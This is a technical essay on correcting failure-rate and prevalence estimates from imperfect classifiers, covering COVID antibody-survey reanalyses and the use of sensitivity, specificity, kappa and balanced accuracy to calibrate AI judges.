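The shortest interval containing 95% of the draws ran from 0% to 1.8%. Gelman and Vehtari (2022) reran the model on the same counts in *Building up to a hierarchical model* and got 0.1% to 1.9%, so whether the interval reaches zero seems to depend on small computational details. Neither interval is strictly comparable with the published 2.5% to 4.2%, because the survey team could not share the individual data needed for demographic weighting.

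Because the model estimates prevalence and test accuracy together, the survey results also provide information about the test. Larremore, Fosdick and colleagues (2022) give an example in *Optimizing prevalence estimates for a novel pathogen by reducing uncertainty*. In it, 95 of 100 uninfected samples test negative, but only 10 of 1,000 people surveyed test positive. A specificity of 95% would have produced about 50 positives even if nobody were infected, so the model raises its most likely value for specificity to 97.7%. With specificity fixed at 95%, the Rogan–Gladen formula would return a negative prevalence.

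Bayesian estimates, like estimates truncated at zero, are too high on average for a model that never fails. The example judge raised 12 false alarms on 400 acceptable validation responses. If it flags 3% of such a model's 10,000 responses, the average of the draws is about 0.8%.

### When accuracy varies between sites

Later in April the survey team released a second version that used 13 studies of the test's specificity and three of its sensitivity. The specificity studies had 16 false positives among 3,324 samples, again about 0.5%. Pooling these studies makes specificity look well known, and the exact interval of 0.7% to 1.9% mentioned earlier relies on that pooling.

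But the false positives were unevenly spread. In Gelman and Vehtari's counts, seven studies had none in 2,412 samples and the other six had 16 in 912, or 1.8%. Sorting the studies by their results exaggerates the contrast, but chance is still a poor explanation. The largest study had none in 1,102 samples, when a constant rate would have produced about five. If conditions in the survey resembled those in the six studies that had false positives, all 50 of the survey's positives could be false.

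Gelman and Carpenter therefore let each study j have its own accuracy:

- logit(Spⱼ) ~ Normal(μ₀, σ₀)
- logit(Seⱼ) ~ Normal(μ₁, σ₁),

where logit(x) = log(x/(1 − x)) stretches the range from 0 to 1 over the whole number line. The survey counts as one more study, with its own sensitivity and specificity but no validation data. A model of this kind is called hierarchical. If σ₀ and σ₁ are zero, every study has the same accuracy and the model is equivalent to pooling. The larger they are, the less the earlier studies reveal about the survey.

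These two numbers also need priors. Gelman and Carpenter first used a weak prior, the positive half of a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. They then reduced the standard deviation to 0.3.

| 95% interval | Weak priors | Stronger priors |
|---|---|---|
| Infection rate | 0% to 16% | 0.1% to 2.1% |
| Sensitivity in the survey | 6.5% to 100% | 62% to 96% |
| Specificity in the survey | 98.7% to 100% | 98.7% to 99.9% |

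Even though only 1.5% of people tested positive, the infection rate could have been 16% if the test had detected only a tenth of infections. Three studies of the test's sensitivity were too few to rule out very large variation between sites, and the weak prior did not rule it out either. The median estimate was 1.6% with both priors.

Gelman and Carpenter varied the two priors separately. A weak prior on specificity caused few problems, because 13 studies provided information about specificity. The prior on sensitivity had to have a standard deviation of 0.5 or less, or the upper end of the interval was hardly constrained. A weak prior can look cautious and still decide the result when data are thin. Here, the weak prior on sensitivity gave a lot of weight to tests that no one would have used.

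Gelman and Carpenter argue that this is no reason to avoid Bayesian methods, because every analysis has to assume something about variation between sites, and pooling assumes there is none. That seems right, but their preferred prior is open to question. The three studies found sensitivities of 92%, 73% and 71%, which suggests a σ₁ of about 0.75 after allowing for sampling error, while the stronger prior gives a 95% chance that σ₁ is below 0.6. They also chose this prior after seeing that the weak one gave an interval too wide to be useful. The upper limit of 2.1% therefore depends heavily on their judgement that such tests don't vary much. The lower limit is better supported, since they report that another statistician, Will Fithian, also could not reject an infection rate of zero with non-Bayesian methods once he let specificity vary.

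### A judge validated only on earlier datasets

Like the survey team, evaluators often have labels from several earlier datasets but none from the present one. Suppose experts labelled 400 responses acceptable in each of five earlier datasets, and the judge wrongly flagged 4, 8, 12, 16 and 20 of them. The judge now flags 4.64% of 10,000 new responses, and its sensitivity is about 85%.

Pooling the five datasets gives a specificity of 97% and a corrected failure rate of 2.0% ± 1.0 points. But the new dataset could resemble any of the five:

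| Specificity from | Specificity | Corrected failure rate |
|---|---|---|
| Dataset 1 | 99% | 4.3% |
| Dataset 2 | 98% | 3.2% |
| Dataset 3 | 97% | 2.0% |
| Dataset 4 | 96% | 0.8% |
| Dataset 5 | 95% | below zero |

Allowing for variation between datasets widens the interval to roughly ± 3.6 points. Labelling more of the old responses would hardly help, because most of the uncertainty is about how the new dataset differs from the old ones. Labelling responses from the new dataset helps far more. Using only 100 labelled acceptable responses from the new dataset gives an interval of about ± 4.0 points, and combining them with the five old datasets in a hierarchical model narrows it to about ± 2.7.

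If the evaluator had only two or three earlier datasets, the prior would largely determine the width of the interval, as it did for Gelman and Carpenter with sensitivity. Bayesian intervals had good coverage in the simulations described earlier, but it may not be as good here, because those simulations gave the test the same accuracy in the validation study and the survey.

### Reporting every rate the data allow

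An evaluator who can't defend a prior may still be willing to assume that the judge's sensitivity is between 0.70 and 0.95 and its specificity between 0.95 and 0.99. The evaluator can then report every value of the true rate that is compatible with the data and those ranges, an approach economists call partial identification.

The calculation needs only the Rogan–Gladen formula. For a given apparent rate, the corrected rate rises with specificity and falls with sensitivity, so the extremes are at the corners of the ranges. With 4.64% of responses flagged, the highest possible failure rate combines the lowest sensitivity with the highest specificity:

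(0.0464 + 0.99 − 1) / (0.70 + 0.99 − 1) = 5.3%.

The opposite corner, where sensitivity and specificity are both 0.95, gives a negative number, so the lower limit is zero. The evaluator reports a failure rate of 0% to 5.3%.

The data also narrow the assumptions. A judge with a specificity below 0.954 would flag more than 4.64% of responses even if none were failures, so the apparent rate rules out the bottom of the assumed range. (Sampling error in 10,000 verdicts blurs this limit slightly, to about 0.95.)

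These limits reflect what the evaluator doesn't know about the judge's accuracy, so unlike a confidence interval, they would stay the same even with a million responses. The middle of the range is not a best estimate, because nothing in the calculation makes 2.6% more likely than 0.5%.

Chen and colleagues, who proved that verdicts alone are compatible with any true rate, show that minimum values for sensitivity and specificity give informative limits. If sensitivity is at least a and specificity at least b, the true rate lies between (p + b − 1)/b and p/a, with the lower limit raised to 0 if it is negative and the upper limit reduced to 1 if it is greater. For a judge that gives pass or fail verdicts, these assumptions do not support a narrower range. In the example, the range is 0% to 6.6%. Chen and colleagues recommend setting a and b to lower confidence limits from a separate validation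 sample, so that the range reflects sampling error in the labels.

*Catching One in Five* (2026) studied a judge that missed most of the defects in conversations with AI agents handling transactions. The paper calculated that a flag rate of 10% implies a true defect rate of 29% to 56%. This range is too narrow because no one had measured the judge's specificity. If specificity were 90%, the judge would flag 10% of conversations even if none had defects, so the range should start at zero.

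### Assumptions that narrow the range

The table shows what the evaluator in the example would gain from knowing more about the judge.

| Sensitivity | Specificity | Possible failure rates |
|---|---|---|
| 0.70 to 0.95 | 0.95 to 0.99 | 0% to 5.3% |
| 0.85 | 0.95 to 0.99 | 0% to 4.3% |
| 0.70 to 0.95 | 0.965 to 0.975 | 1.2% to 3.2% |
| 0.70 to 0.95 | 0.97 | 1.8% to 2.4% |

When failures are rare, knowing the sensitivity exactly helps less than knowing the specificity modestly better. But measuring specificity to within half a percentage point takes thousands of labels. Chen and colleagues also derive limits from predictive values, which can be estimated with fewer labels. If at least a share ρ of flagged responses are failures, the true failure rate is at least ρ·p. Suppose an expert reads 100 randomly chosen flagged responses and finds 37 failures. The 95% interval for the positive predictive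 value is 28% to 47%. Multiplying both ends by the flagged share of 4.64%, then dividing the lower end by a sensitivity of 0.95 and the upper end by 0.70, gives a failure rate of 1.3% to 3.1% without any assumption about specificity.

Using several judges can also narrow the range, because each judge's verdicts set limits on the true rate, which must satisfy all of them. Unlike latent class models, this works no matter how strongly the judges' errors are correlated. In Chen and colleagues' toxicity data, using each judge's own accuracy made the range about half as wide as just counting votes did. If two judges' ranges don't overlap, at least one of the assumed accuracies must be wrong.

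Manski and Molinari (2020), in *Estimating the COVID-19 Infection Rate*, calculated ranges for the share of people in Illinois, New York and Italy who had been infected by 6 April 2020, when at most 1.7% of each population had been tested. They thought it misguided to publish single estimates based on assumptions that few people believed. They assumed instead that positive tests were always right, that 10% to 40% of people who tested negative were infected, and that untested people were no more likely to be infected than tested people. They also used the fact that the number of people ever infected cannot fall over time. The resulting ranges were 0.1% to 51.7% for Illinois, 0.8% to 64.5% for New York and 0.3% to 51.0% for Italy.

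Stoye (2020), in *Bounding Infection Prevalence by Bounding Selectivity and Accuracy of Tests*, pointed out that the assumption about negative tests largely determines the result. If up to 40% of people with negative tests may be infected, the upper limit can never fall below 40%, even if every test is negative. With 10% positive tests, Manski and Molinari's assumption gives an infection rate of 19% to 46% among the people tested, which would require a test that detects only 22% to 53% of infections. Stoye assumed, based on the medical literature, that the test detects 70% to 95% of infections, which gives an infection rate of 10.5% to 14.3%. His ranges were narrow enough to show by mid-April that, in Italy, the virus was deadlier than influenza.

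An evaluator who assumes that 1% to 3% of passed responses are failures makes the same mistake, because this rules out a failure rate below 1%, whatever the judge reports. Assumptions about sensitivity and specificity don't restrict the true rate in advance, and evaluators are more likely to have evidence for them from other datasets.

The assumption about untested people is useful for pipelines that judge only part of the data. In the study by Sharma and colleagues, a weaker model removed about 93% of conversations before the judge saw them, and the judge found severe reality distortion in 0.076% of all conversations. The weaker model may have removed some severe cases. If the judge made no mistakes and the removed conversations were no more likely to be severe than the judged ones, the true rate is between 0.076% and 1.0%. It is probably near the lower end, because it would reach the upper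 end only if the screening did no better than chance. If an expert read 1,000 of the removed conversations and found no severe cases, the upper limit would fall to about 0.4%.

### Several answers from the same survey

Toulis analysed the Santa Clara survey with a form of test inversion, the method described earlier, that has guaranteed coverage in samples of any size. (He used a larger set of infected samples, of which the test had detected 178 of 197.)

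| Analysis of the Santa Clara survey | Infection rate |
|---|---|
| Original preprint, weighted by demographics | 2.5% to 4.2% |
| Gelman and Carpenter, same accuracy everywhere | 0% to 1.8% |
| Gelman and Carpenter, accuracy varies, weak priors | 0% to 16% |
| Gelman and Carpenter, accuracy varies, stronger priors | 0.1% to 2.1% |
| Toulis | 0% to 2% |
| Toulis, if the false positive rate is about 0.5% | 0.7% to 1.5% |

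Apart from the weak-prior result, the reanalyses agree closely, and all show that the survey could not support the claim of 50 to 85 times as many infections as confirmed cases. Gelman and Carpenter say that Bayesian methods were convenient here but not necessary. Toulis's method gave an infection rate of 13% to 17% for a survey in New York State, where a false positive rate of around 1% mattered much less because many people had been infected.

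A Bayesian interval looks like a finding from data even when it comes mostly from the prior, so the evaluator should rerun the model with other plausible priors and report how far the limits move. Bounds calculated from an assumed range for the judge's accuracy make the assumptions visible, but they are invalid if the judge's real specificity is outside that range. People tend to choose these ranges too narrowly, and a range of 0.95 to 0.99 chosen without evidence is no safer than a prior.

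Guaranteed coverage can also make a method overcautious. Toulis gives the example of no infections, a false positive rate of 1.5% and a sensitivity of 80%. The data are about 23,000 times less likely under this combination than under one close to the best fit, but the basic version of his method keeps it. The combination should probably have been rejected, because a test with 80% sensitivity would detect 178 or more of 197 infected samples less than one time in a thousand. Toulis considers keeping it a strength, since other methods may ignore such possibilities. His sharper version, which gave the 0.7% to 1.5% in the table, is the better choice when there is enough computing power.

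### Bayesian models for AI judges

The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced AI models, has published a Bayesian framework for language models that grade other models. Dubois, Coppock and colleagues (2025), in *Skewed Score*, use regression to evaluate the graded models and the grader at the same time. For scores from 1 to 10, the simplest version is

φ = β₀ + β₁·grader + β₂·model,

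where "grader" is +1 for the AI judge and −1 for the human, and "model" is +1 or −1 for the two models under study. The number φ is a position on an unobserved quality scale, which a set of estimated cut points divides into the ten scores. The judge's average leniency compared with the human is 2β₁, and the difference between the models is 2β₂. Both come with intervals.

Dubois and colleagues also add a term for each pairing of grader and model, which can reveal a judge that favours its own developer's model, and a term for length, which can reveal a preference for long answers. With several humans and several judges, a hierarchical version estimates the typical leniency of each group and shrinks individual graders' estimates towards it, much as Gelman and Carpenter did with test sites. All the examples use simulated data, so they show how to use the framework but don't measure how biased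 real judges are.

The framework is useful for diagnosing a judge, but it does not estimate sensitivity or specificity, which matter for failure rates. A grader effect near zero means only that the judge and the human flag about the same share of responses. In the jailbreak experiment described earlier, OpenAI Moderation flagged close to the same share as the human but missed 35 of 48 harmful responses.

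The terms for favouritism can also mislead when verdicts are pass or fail. Suppose the example judge (sensitivity 85%, specificity 97%) grades one model that fails 2% of the time and another that fails 20% of the time. It flags 4.6% of the first model's responses and 19.4% of the second's, so compared with the human labels it looks harsh on the better model and slightly lenient on the worse one. A regression would report this as a bias in favour of the worse model, even though the judge treats both the same way. Adding the expert's label for each response as a predictor of the judge's verdict would avoid this, because the regression would then estimate sensitivity and specificity.

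Several papers from 2026 correct judges' scores more directly. *Two Ways to De-Bias an LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026) predicts the human score as α + (β × the judge's score), with priors centred on α = 0 and β = 1, the values for a judge that needs no correction. These priors are weak, so a few human scores can move the corrected score far from the judge's score. This is a calibration method, so it needs human scores for responses like those under study.

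In *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges*, Shen, Balashankar and colleagues (2026) estimate the failure rate, sensitivity and false-alarm rate together by maximum likelihood. They use a small random sample with human labels and a large one with only the judge's verdicts. The estimates of sensitivity and the false-alarm rate must fall within 75% Bayesian intervals calculated from the human labels. If the judge caught 17 of 20 labelled failures, for instance, the estimated sensitivity would have to be between roughly 72% and 91%.

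A 75% interval misses the true value about a quarter of the time, so both true error rates will be inside their limits in only about 56% of evaluations. Shen and colleagues accept the resulting bias in exchange for lower variance. Tighter limits add more bias, and looser ones do little to reduce variance. The method reduced mean squared error by up to about 9% compared with the alternatives, roughly the same improvement as 10% more labels would give. Estimating separate error rates for responses where the judge was more or less confident reduced mean squared error by up to about 30%. The modest gain from the limits alone is unsurprising, because they come from the same labels as the rest of the estimate and add no new information about the judge.

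The Rogan–Gladen correction in *Validating the Comparison, Not Just the Scorer* estimated the scorer's accuracy from only 48 labelled responses for each type of prompt, so the interval for the corrected difference spanned more than 30 points. The study also had another language model label all the responses being compared, 300 for each type of prompt. The difference calculated directly from those labels was 7.0 points, with an interval from 2.1 to 11.8.

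## 2023 to 2025: why agreement and kappa say little about rates

Evaluators in these years typically checked an AI judge by comparing its verdicts with human labels and reporting the percentage that matched or Cohen's kappa, which adjusts that percentage for chance agreement. Both numbers change with the true failure rate even when the judge stays the same, and neither measures how far the judge's reported rate is from the true one.

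### Percentage agreement

Fiedler credits Lianmin Zheng and colleagues' 2023 MT-Bench paper with helping to establish language models as judges. Zheng and colleagues asked GPT-4 and people which of two chatbot answers was better. GPT-4 matched the human choice more than 80% of the time, about as often as two people matched each other. In *Balanced Accuracy*, a 2025 paper on choosing judges, Collot, Fraser and colleagues consider agreement suitable for comparisons like these, where the two labels are about equally common.

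Agreement is much less informative when one label is rare. In the running example, the judge misses 30 failures and raises 294 false alarms among 10,000 responses. It therefore agrees with the expert on 96.8% of responses, which is less than the 98% a judge would reach by passing every response.

High agreement does limit the bias. The difference between false alarms and misses can't exceed their total, so the judge's rate can't differ from the expert's by more than the share of responses on which they disagree. For the example judge, that limit is 3.2 percentage points, which is small compared with a true rate of 40% but larger than a true rate of 2%.

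Two judges that err in opposite directions can be twice as far apart. *Judging the Judges* (2024) found that judges with more than 90% agreement could still differ by more than 10 points in the scores they assigned. It recommended Scott's π, a statistic similar to kappa, because π separated good judges from bad ones more clearly. Llama-3 8B agreed with people well over 80% of the time but had a π of only 0.59.

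### Adjusting for chance

Jacob Cohen introduced kappa in 1960. If Pₒ is the observed agreement and Pₑ is the agreement expected from two raters who label independently but keep their own flag rates, then

κ = (Pₒ − Pₑ) / (1 − Pₑ).

The example judge flags 4.64% of responses and the expert labels 2% as failures. By chance, they would both flag 0.0464 × 0.02, or 0.09%, and both pass 0.9536 × 0.98, or 93.45%. Pₑ is therefore 0.9355, and

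κ = (0.9676 − 0.9355) / (1 − 0.9355) = 0.50.

Kappa is one for perfect agreement and zero for agreement no better than chance, so a judge that passes everything gets zero. But it also depends on the true rate. In terms of the quantities used so far,

κ = 2π(1 − π)J / [π(1 − p) + p(1 − π)].

The table applies this to the example judge, with sensitivity fixed at 85% and specificity at 97%.

| True rate | Agreement | Kappa |
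|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 97.0% | 0.05 |
| 2% | 96.8% | 0.50 |
| 10% | 95.8% | 0.78 |
| 50% | 91.0% | 0.82 |

From the first row of the table to the last, agreement falls while kappa rises. On the Landis and Koch scale, which many papers use to describe kappa values, the same judge moves from "slight" to "almost perfect" agreement. At a true rate of 50%, kappa equals J.

*Reliability without Validity* (2026) calls the gap between raw agreement and kappa "kappa deflation" and uses it to measure how much raw agreement overstates a judge's ability to discriminate. For the example judge, the gap is 0.47 when the true failure rate is 2% and 0.09 when it is 50%. A large gap may therefore mean only that failures are rare in the dataset.

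### Errors that cancel

The bias of a reported rate depends on false alarms minus misses, but agreement depends only on their sum. Kappa also depends on the two flag rates, but judges with very different biases can still have the same kappa.

A judge with a sensitivity of 55% and a specificity of 95% reports the correct failure rate when 10% of responses are failures. Among 10,000 responses, it misses 450 of the 1,000 failures and wrongly flags 450 other responses, so it still reports 1,000 failures. Its kappa is 0.50, the same as the example judge's, but the example judge reports more than twice the true rate of 2%.

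The true rates differ in that comparison, but even when they are equal, the judge with the higher kappa can report a less accurate rate. At a true rate of 10%, the example judge has a kappa of 0.78 and reports 11.2%, while the judge with the lower kappa reports exactly 10%. The lower-kappa judge is exact only at that true rate, though, and would report 6% if the true rate were 2%.

*Validating the Comparison, Not Just the Scorer* tested an automatic scorer on 288 responses to questions about invented films, cities and scientists, using another language model's labels as the reference. The two agreed on 92.4% of responses, and kappa, calculated from the published counts, was 0.85. But 18 of the 22 disagreements were false alarms, so the scorer reported unsupported claims in 47.9% of responses, compared with 43.1% under the reference labels.

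### Kappa's paradoxes and its defenders

Medical researchers argued about these properties decades earlier. In 1990 Alvan Feinstein and Domenic Cicchetti described two paradoxes in a pair of papers called *High agreement but low kappa*. Shankar and Bangdiwala (2014) illustrate both in *Observer agreement paradoxes in 2x2 tables*.

The first paradox is that kappa can be low despite high agreement when one category is rare. Two raters who agree on 85 of 100 cases have a kappa of 0.70 if positives and negatives are about equally common, but 0.32 if both call most cases positive.

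The second is more troubling for anyone estimating a rate, because kappa can be higher when the raters disagree about how common positives are. In one example, each rater calls 90 of 100 cases positive, they give the same label in 90 cases, and kappa is 0.44. In another, they also give the same label in 90 cases, but one calls 80 positive and the other 70, and kappa is 0.74. If one rater in each pair were an expert and the other an AI judge, only the judge with the lower kappa would have reported the same rate as the expert.

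Cicchetti and Feinstein proposed reporting agreement on positives and negatives separately. Positive agreement is twice the number of cases that both raters flag, divided by the total number of flags from the two raters. Machine-learning researchers call this the F1 score. It still falls when positives are rare. For the example judge, it is 0.51 at a true rate of 2% and 0.90 at 50%.

Other statisticians proposed replacements for kappa. The prevalence- and bias-adjusted kappa, or PABAK, is just 2Pₒ − 1. Gwet's AC1 replaces Pₑ with 2q(1 − q), where q is the average of the two flag rates. Shankar and Bangdiwala recommend the B-statistic. Its numerator is the square of the number of cases both raters flag plus the square of the number both pass. Its denominator is the product of the raters' flag counts plus the product of their pass counts. All three stay high when failures are rare, which is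 exactly what is wrong with them here:

| Judge, at a true rate of 2% | Agreement | PABAK | AC1 | B-statistic | Kappa | Reported rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Running example | 96.8% | 0.94 | 0.97 | 0.97 | 0.50 | 4.6% |
| Flags 2% at random | 96.1% | 0.92 | 0.96 | 0.96 | 0 | 2.0% |
| Passes everything | 98.0% | 0.96 | 0.98 | 0.98 | 0 | 0% |

The replacements rank a judge that finds 85% of failures below one that never flags anything. Kappa at least identifies the two useless judges, but one of them happens to report the correct rate.

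Vach and Gerke (2023) defend kappa on similar grounds in *Gwet's AC1 is not a substitute for Cohen's kappa*. They argue that any reasonable measure must take prevalence into account. If two raters each call 90% of cases positive, the lowest possible agreement is 80%. At that minimum, AC1 is still 0.76, while kappa is −0.11.

A low kappa can also point to a real weakness. Kowalska, Holz and colleagues (2026), in *Challenges and Misinterpretations of Cohen's Kappa in Agreement Studies in Ophthalmology*, describe two examiners who each examined the left eyes of 60 dogs to decide which dogs were fit for breeding. They agreed on 53 dogs, but kappa was only 0.18. Artificially rebalancing the data, with the same number of disagreements, raised it to 0.77. Still, anyone who cared about the rejections would have reason to worry, because both examiners rejected only one of the eight dogs that at least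 one of them rejected.

Papers on AI judges have drawn opposite conclusions from this literature. *Using LLM-as-a-Judge/Jury to Advance Scalable, Clinically-Validated Safety Evaluations of Model Responses* (2026), which studied responses to users with signs of psychosis, chose kappa on the grounds that it is robust to class imbalance. Its three judges had kappas of 0.56 to 0.75 against a human consensus, and the values for individual criteria ranged from 0.34 to 1.00. Some of that variation may reflect differences in how common each problem was. *Debiasing as a Measurement Intervention* (2026) reported raw agreement, PABAK and AC1 instead of kappa because its validation sets were skewed. *LLM Judges Inconsistently Disagree Across Safety Criteria and Harm Categories* (2026) kept kappa and added raw agreement, which is the safer choice.

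Rarity can't explain every low kappa. In *SWE-MISBEHAVIOR* (2026), a benchmark of rule-breaking by coding agents, Gemini 3 Flash had a kappa of 0.85 for violations involving reading files, but −0.01 and −0.02 for two rare kinds of violation. The paper attributes such values largely to the prevalence paradox. But kappa always has the same sign as J, so rarity can push it towards zero but can't make it negative. A negative kappa means that the judge flagged a smaller share of the rare violations than of the other cases in the labelled sample. With so few violations, this could be chance, but it is no evidence that the judge can detect them.

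### Choosing judges by balanced accuracy

Collot and colleagues argue that agreement measures are unsuitable when a trusted label exists, because evaluators then want to know how accurately the judge reproduces that label and don't need to correct for chance agreement. The researchers want a measure that doesn't depend on the true rate, treats both kinds of error equally, and stays the same if someone swaps the names of the two labels.

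J meets all three conditions. If a judge makes errors at the same rates on two models, the measured difference between their failure rates is also J times the true difference. Collot and colleagues recommend reporting J as balanced accuracy, (Se + Sp)/2, because people find a scale from 0 to 1 easier to read. Balanced accuracy equals (J + 1)/2, so it ranks judges in the same order as J. The example judge has a balanced accuracy of 0.91, which is also its raw agreement when half the responses are failures.

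They illustrate the argument with two pairs of judges, each tested on 1,000 labelled responses from private datasets. In both pairs, judge B has higher accuracy, but judge A has higher balanced accuracy. The last two columns of the table below follow from the published counts. The standard errors assume 10,000 verdicts and known error rates.

| Dataset | Judge | Accuracy | J | Reported rate | Standard error after correction |
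|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safety violations, true rate 8.3% | A | 85% | 0.61 | 19.6% | 0.65 points |
| | B | 90% | 0.49 | 11.6% | 0.65 points |
| Response format, true rate 20% | A | 83% | 0.225 | 7.0% | 1.13 points |
| | B | 84% | 0.20 | 4.0% | 0.98 points |

The table doesn't really support Collot and colleagues' claim that judge A is the better choice in both cases. On the safety data, judge A's raw rate is much further from the true rate than judge B's. This error matters less when comparing models, because a constant false-alarm rate cancels when one model's rate is subtracted from another's. But false alarms also add sampling noise, which can hide a difference between models. On the safety data, this noise offsets judge A's whole advantage, and on the format data, judge A would need about a third more responses than judge B to estimate the rate equally well.

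Their simulation provides better support. It covered 100,000 scenarios, each with three judges and five models whose true violation rates ranged from 1% to 50%. They used each measure to choose a judge, based on a labelled set, and defined the best judge as the one that ordered the most pairs of models correctly.

| Measure used to choose | Chose the best judge | Average loss in correctly ordered pairs |
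|---|---|---|
| Balanced accuracy | 75.2% | 3.3 points |
| Macro-F1 (F1 averaged over both labels) | 70.7% | 4.9 points |
| Accuracy | 67.5% | 6.7 points |
| F1 | 61.7% | 9.4 points |

When violations became very rare in the labelled set, the loss from using accuracy more than doubled, while the loss from using balanced accuracy rose only slightly. Labelling more than one or two thousand examples brought little further improvement for any measure.

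The simulated judges were unusually varied, however. Their sensitivities and false-alarm rates were drawn uniformly from 0% to 100%, so half of them did worse than chance. Evaluators usually have to choose between two decent judges, which is harder than avoiding one that does worse than chance. The simulation also left out kappa, so it doesn't show how much worse kappa would have been. Still, balanced accuracy is a better default than accuracy or F1 when the labelled set has a different failure rate from the data under study.

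### What J leaves out

J gives a percentage point of sensitivity the same weight as a percentage point of specificity, even though the two are not equally valuable when failures are rare. The three judges below all have a J of 0.82 and a balanced accuracy of 0.91, and each evaluates 10,000 responses with a true failure rate of 2%.

| Sensitivity | Specificity | Reported rate | Standard error after correction |
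|---|---|---|---|
| 97% | 85% | 16.6% | 0.45 points |
| 85% | 97% | 4.6% | 0.26 points |
| 82.2% | 99.8% | 1.8% | 0.16 points |

J also doesn't show which of the two error rates is estimated more precisely. In the running example, with 200 labelled failures and 400 labelled acceptable responses, J has a 95% interval of about 0.82 ± 0.05. Roughly 90% of its variance comes from the sensitivity estimate, but 94% of the variance in the corrected failure rate comes from the specificity estimate. Labelling more failures would therefore make J more precise but hardly improve the corrected rate.

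Collot and colleagues acknowledge that no single number describes a judge's errors, and they advise evaluators to look at the underlying counts as well. A low J is still a useful sign that a correction will be unstable, and Fiedler uses it that way for corrected comparisons between models.

### Where kappa is still useful

Kappa is more suitable when neither rater's labels count as the truth. *Measuring agreement of administrative data with chart data* notes that medical researchers commonly use it when they have no gold standard. An evaluator can use it to check whether two experts apply a labelling guideline the same way before treating either expert's labels as the reference. If their kappa is low on a reasonably balanced sample, the guideline probably needs work, and a precise estimate of the judge's error rates against one expert's labels would mean little.

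High agreement between two runs of the same judge is weaker evidence. *Reliability without Validity* points out that a judge will repeat its verdicts perfectly if it always picks the first of two answers.

Kappa can also help in studying associations instead of rates, such as whether harmful responses are more common in long conversations. Thompson and Walter showed in *A Reappraisal of the Kappa Coefficient* (1988) that, under certain conditions, kappa indicates how much labelling errors weaken an odds ratio, a standard measure of association. *Clarifying the reliability paradox* also uses kappa to estimate how much errors in group labels, such as "patient" and "control", shrink the observed difference between groups.

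For a failure rate, the four counts of right and wrong verdicts are more useful than agreement, kappa or J, because readers can calculate all three from the counts, as well as the two error rates needed for a correction. Readers also need to know how the evaluator chose the labelled responses, so that they can check for verification bias.

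## November 2025 to January 2026: judges are corrected, and the method is challenged

In November 2025, Lee and colleagues combined the Rogan–Gladen estimate and the Lang–Reiczigel interval into a procedure for AI judges. Two months later, *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* compared that estimate with four alternatives and found that it had the largest variance. Both papers appeared at ICML 2026, a machine-learning conference, and each is right about the case it studies. Other methods make better use of the expert labels when those labels come from a random sample of the responses under study, but these methods are biased when the labelled set has a different failure rate. The Rogan–Gladen estimate is not necessarily biased in that case.

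### A correction and an interval for judges

Lee and colleagues write that earlier discussions of judge errors dealt mainly with bias and did not offer a valid interval. They provide a few lines of Python that calculate the corrected rate and its interval.

Their main simulation uses the judge from their earlier example, with a sensitivity of 90% and a specificity of 70%. They count a correct answer as positive. Counting a failure as positive instead swaps the two figures, giving a sensitivity of 70% and a specificity of 90%. The corrected failure rate is one minus the corrected accuracy.

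Each simulated evaluation had 1,000 judged answers and a separate 200 labelled answers, of which half were correct. Lee and colleagues ran 10,000 evaluations at each of 21 true accuracies, from 0% to 100% in five-point steps. Intervals around the raw rate almost never contained the true accuracy, except at a few values where the judge's errors nearly cancelled out. The corrected intervals contained it about 95% of the time at every accuracy.

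These intervals can be too wide to be informative, even with good coverage. At a true failure rate of 5%, the lowest nonzero rate in the simulation, the variance formula gives an interval of about ± 10 points. The evaluator would learn only that the failure rate is probably below 15%.

Dividing by an estimated J also leaves a small bias, which shrinks as the number of labels m grows. For a judge that is right with probability q on both classes and a labelled set split equally between them, Lee and colleagues show that the corrected estimate has less bias than the raw one when m is above roughly 2q/(2q − 1)². This threshold is only about 30 labels even when q = 0.6, so bias is rarely a reason to keep the raw estimate, although variance often is.

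### Win rates and rankings on Chatbot Arena

Lee and colleagues also tested the procedure on Chatbot Arena, where users vote for the better of two answers. They estimated how often users preferred each of six models, from LLaMA-13B to GPT-4, over randomly chosen opponents. In each of 100 random splits, they measured the errors of the judge, GPT-4.1 mini, against the human votes on 10% of the comparisons, then estimated the win rate from its verdicts on the other 90%.

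The raw win rates were biased for all six models, and the correction brought the average bias close to zero. The 95% intervals contained the true win rate in 95% to 99% of splits, depending on the model. The intervals were 18 to 27 percentage points wide, which is too wide to distinguish Alpaca-13B (35.8% win rate) from FastChat-T5 (30.0%).

The noise also affects rankings. Lee and colleagues checked how often the estimated win rates put all six models in the same order as the human votes.

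| Judge | Share of comparisons with human labels | Correct order, raw | Correct order, corrected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 10% | 0% | 37% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 10% | 7% | 40% |
| GPT-4.1 | 10% | 86% | 46% |
| GPT-4.1 | 40% | 61% | 75% |

Any two splits that leave 90% of the comparisons for the judge share most of them, so the raw rankings hardly change between splits. Gemini 3 Flash therefore gets the order wrong every time, while GPT-4.1 usually gets it right. The correction removes the judge's bias but adds noise from each small labelled set. For GPT-4.1, that noise did more harm than the bias until the labelled share reached 40%.

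### Dividing labels between failures and acceptable responses

The expert labels are the expensive part, so Lee and colleagues also propose a way to divide them between the two classes. The evaluator first labels a pilot sample, for example ten responses of each class, and uses it to estimate the judge's error rates. The remaining labels then bring the totals as close as possible to the ratio

m₀/m₁ = (1/p − 1) · √[(1 − Sp)/(1 − Se)].

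The rule assigns more labels to the more common class and to the class on which the judge makes more errors. It uses the apparent rate p in place of the true rate, which is reasonable only if the judge is accurate enough. This substitution works poorly when failures are rare. In the running example, p is more than twice the true rate, and the rule gives a ratio of about 9 to 1, while the best ratio is 23 to 1.

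The mistake costs almost nothing, as the intervals for 600 labels and 10,000 judged responses show:

| Split | Acceptable responses | Failures | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal | 300 | 300 | ± 2.4 points |
| Lee and colleagues' rule | 541 | 59 | ± 1.8 points |
| Best possible | 575 | 25 | ± 1.8 points |
| Random sample, on average | 588 | 12 | ± 1.8 points |

Noise in the pilot also has little effect on the interval. The example judge will usually raise no false alarms on ten acceptable responses. The procedure adds one flagged and one passed response to each class, so it would then estimate the false-alarm rate as 1/12, or 8%, instead of 3%. If the judge also catches nine of the ten pilot failures, the rule gives a ratio of about 14 to 1, and the interval is still ± 1.8 points.

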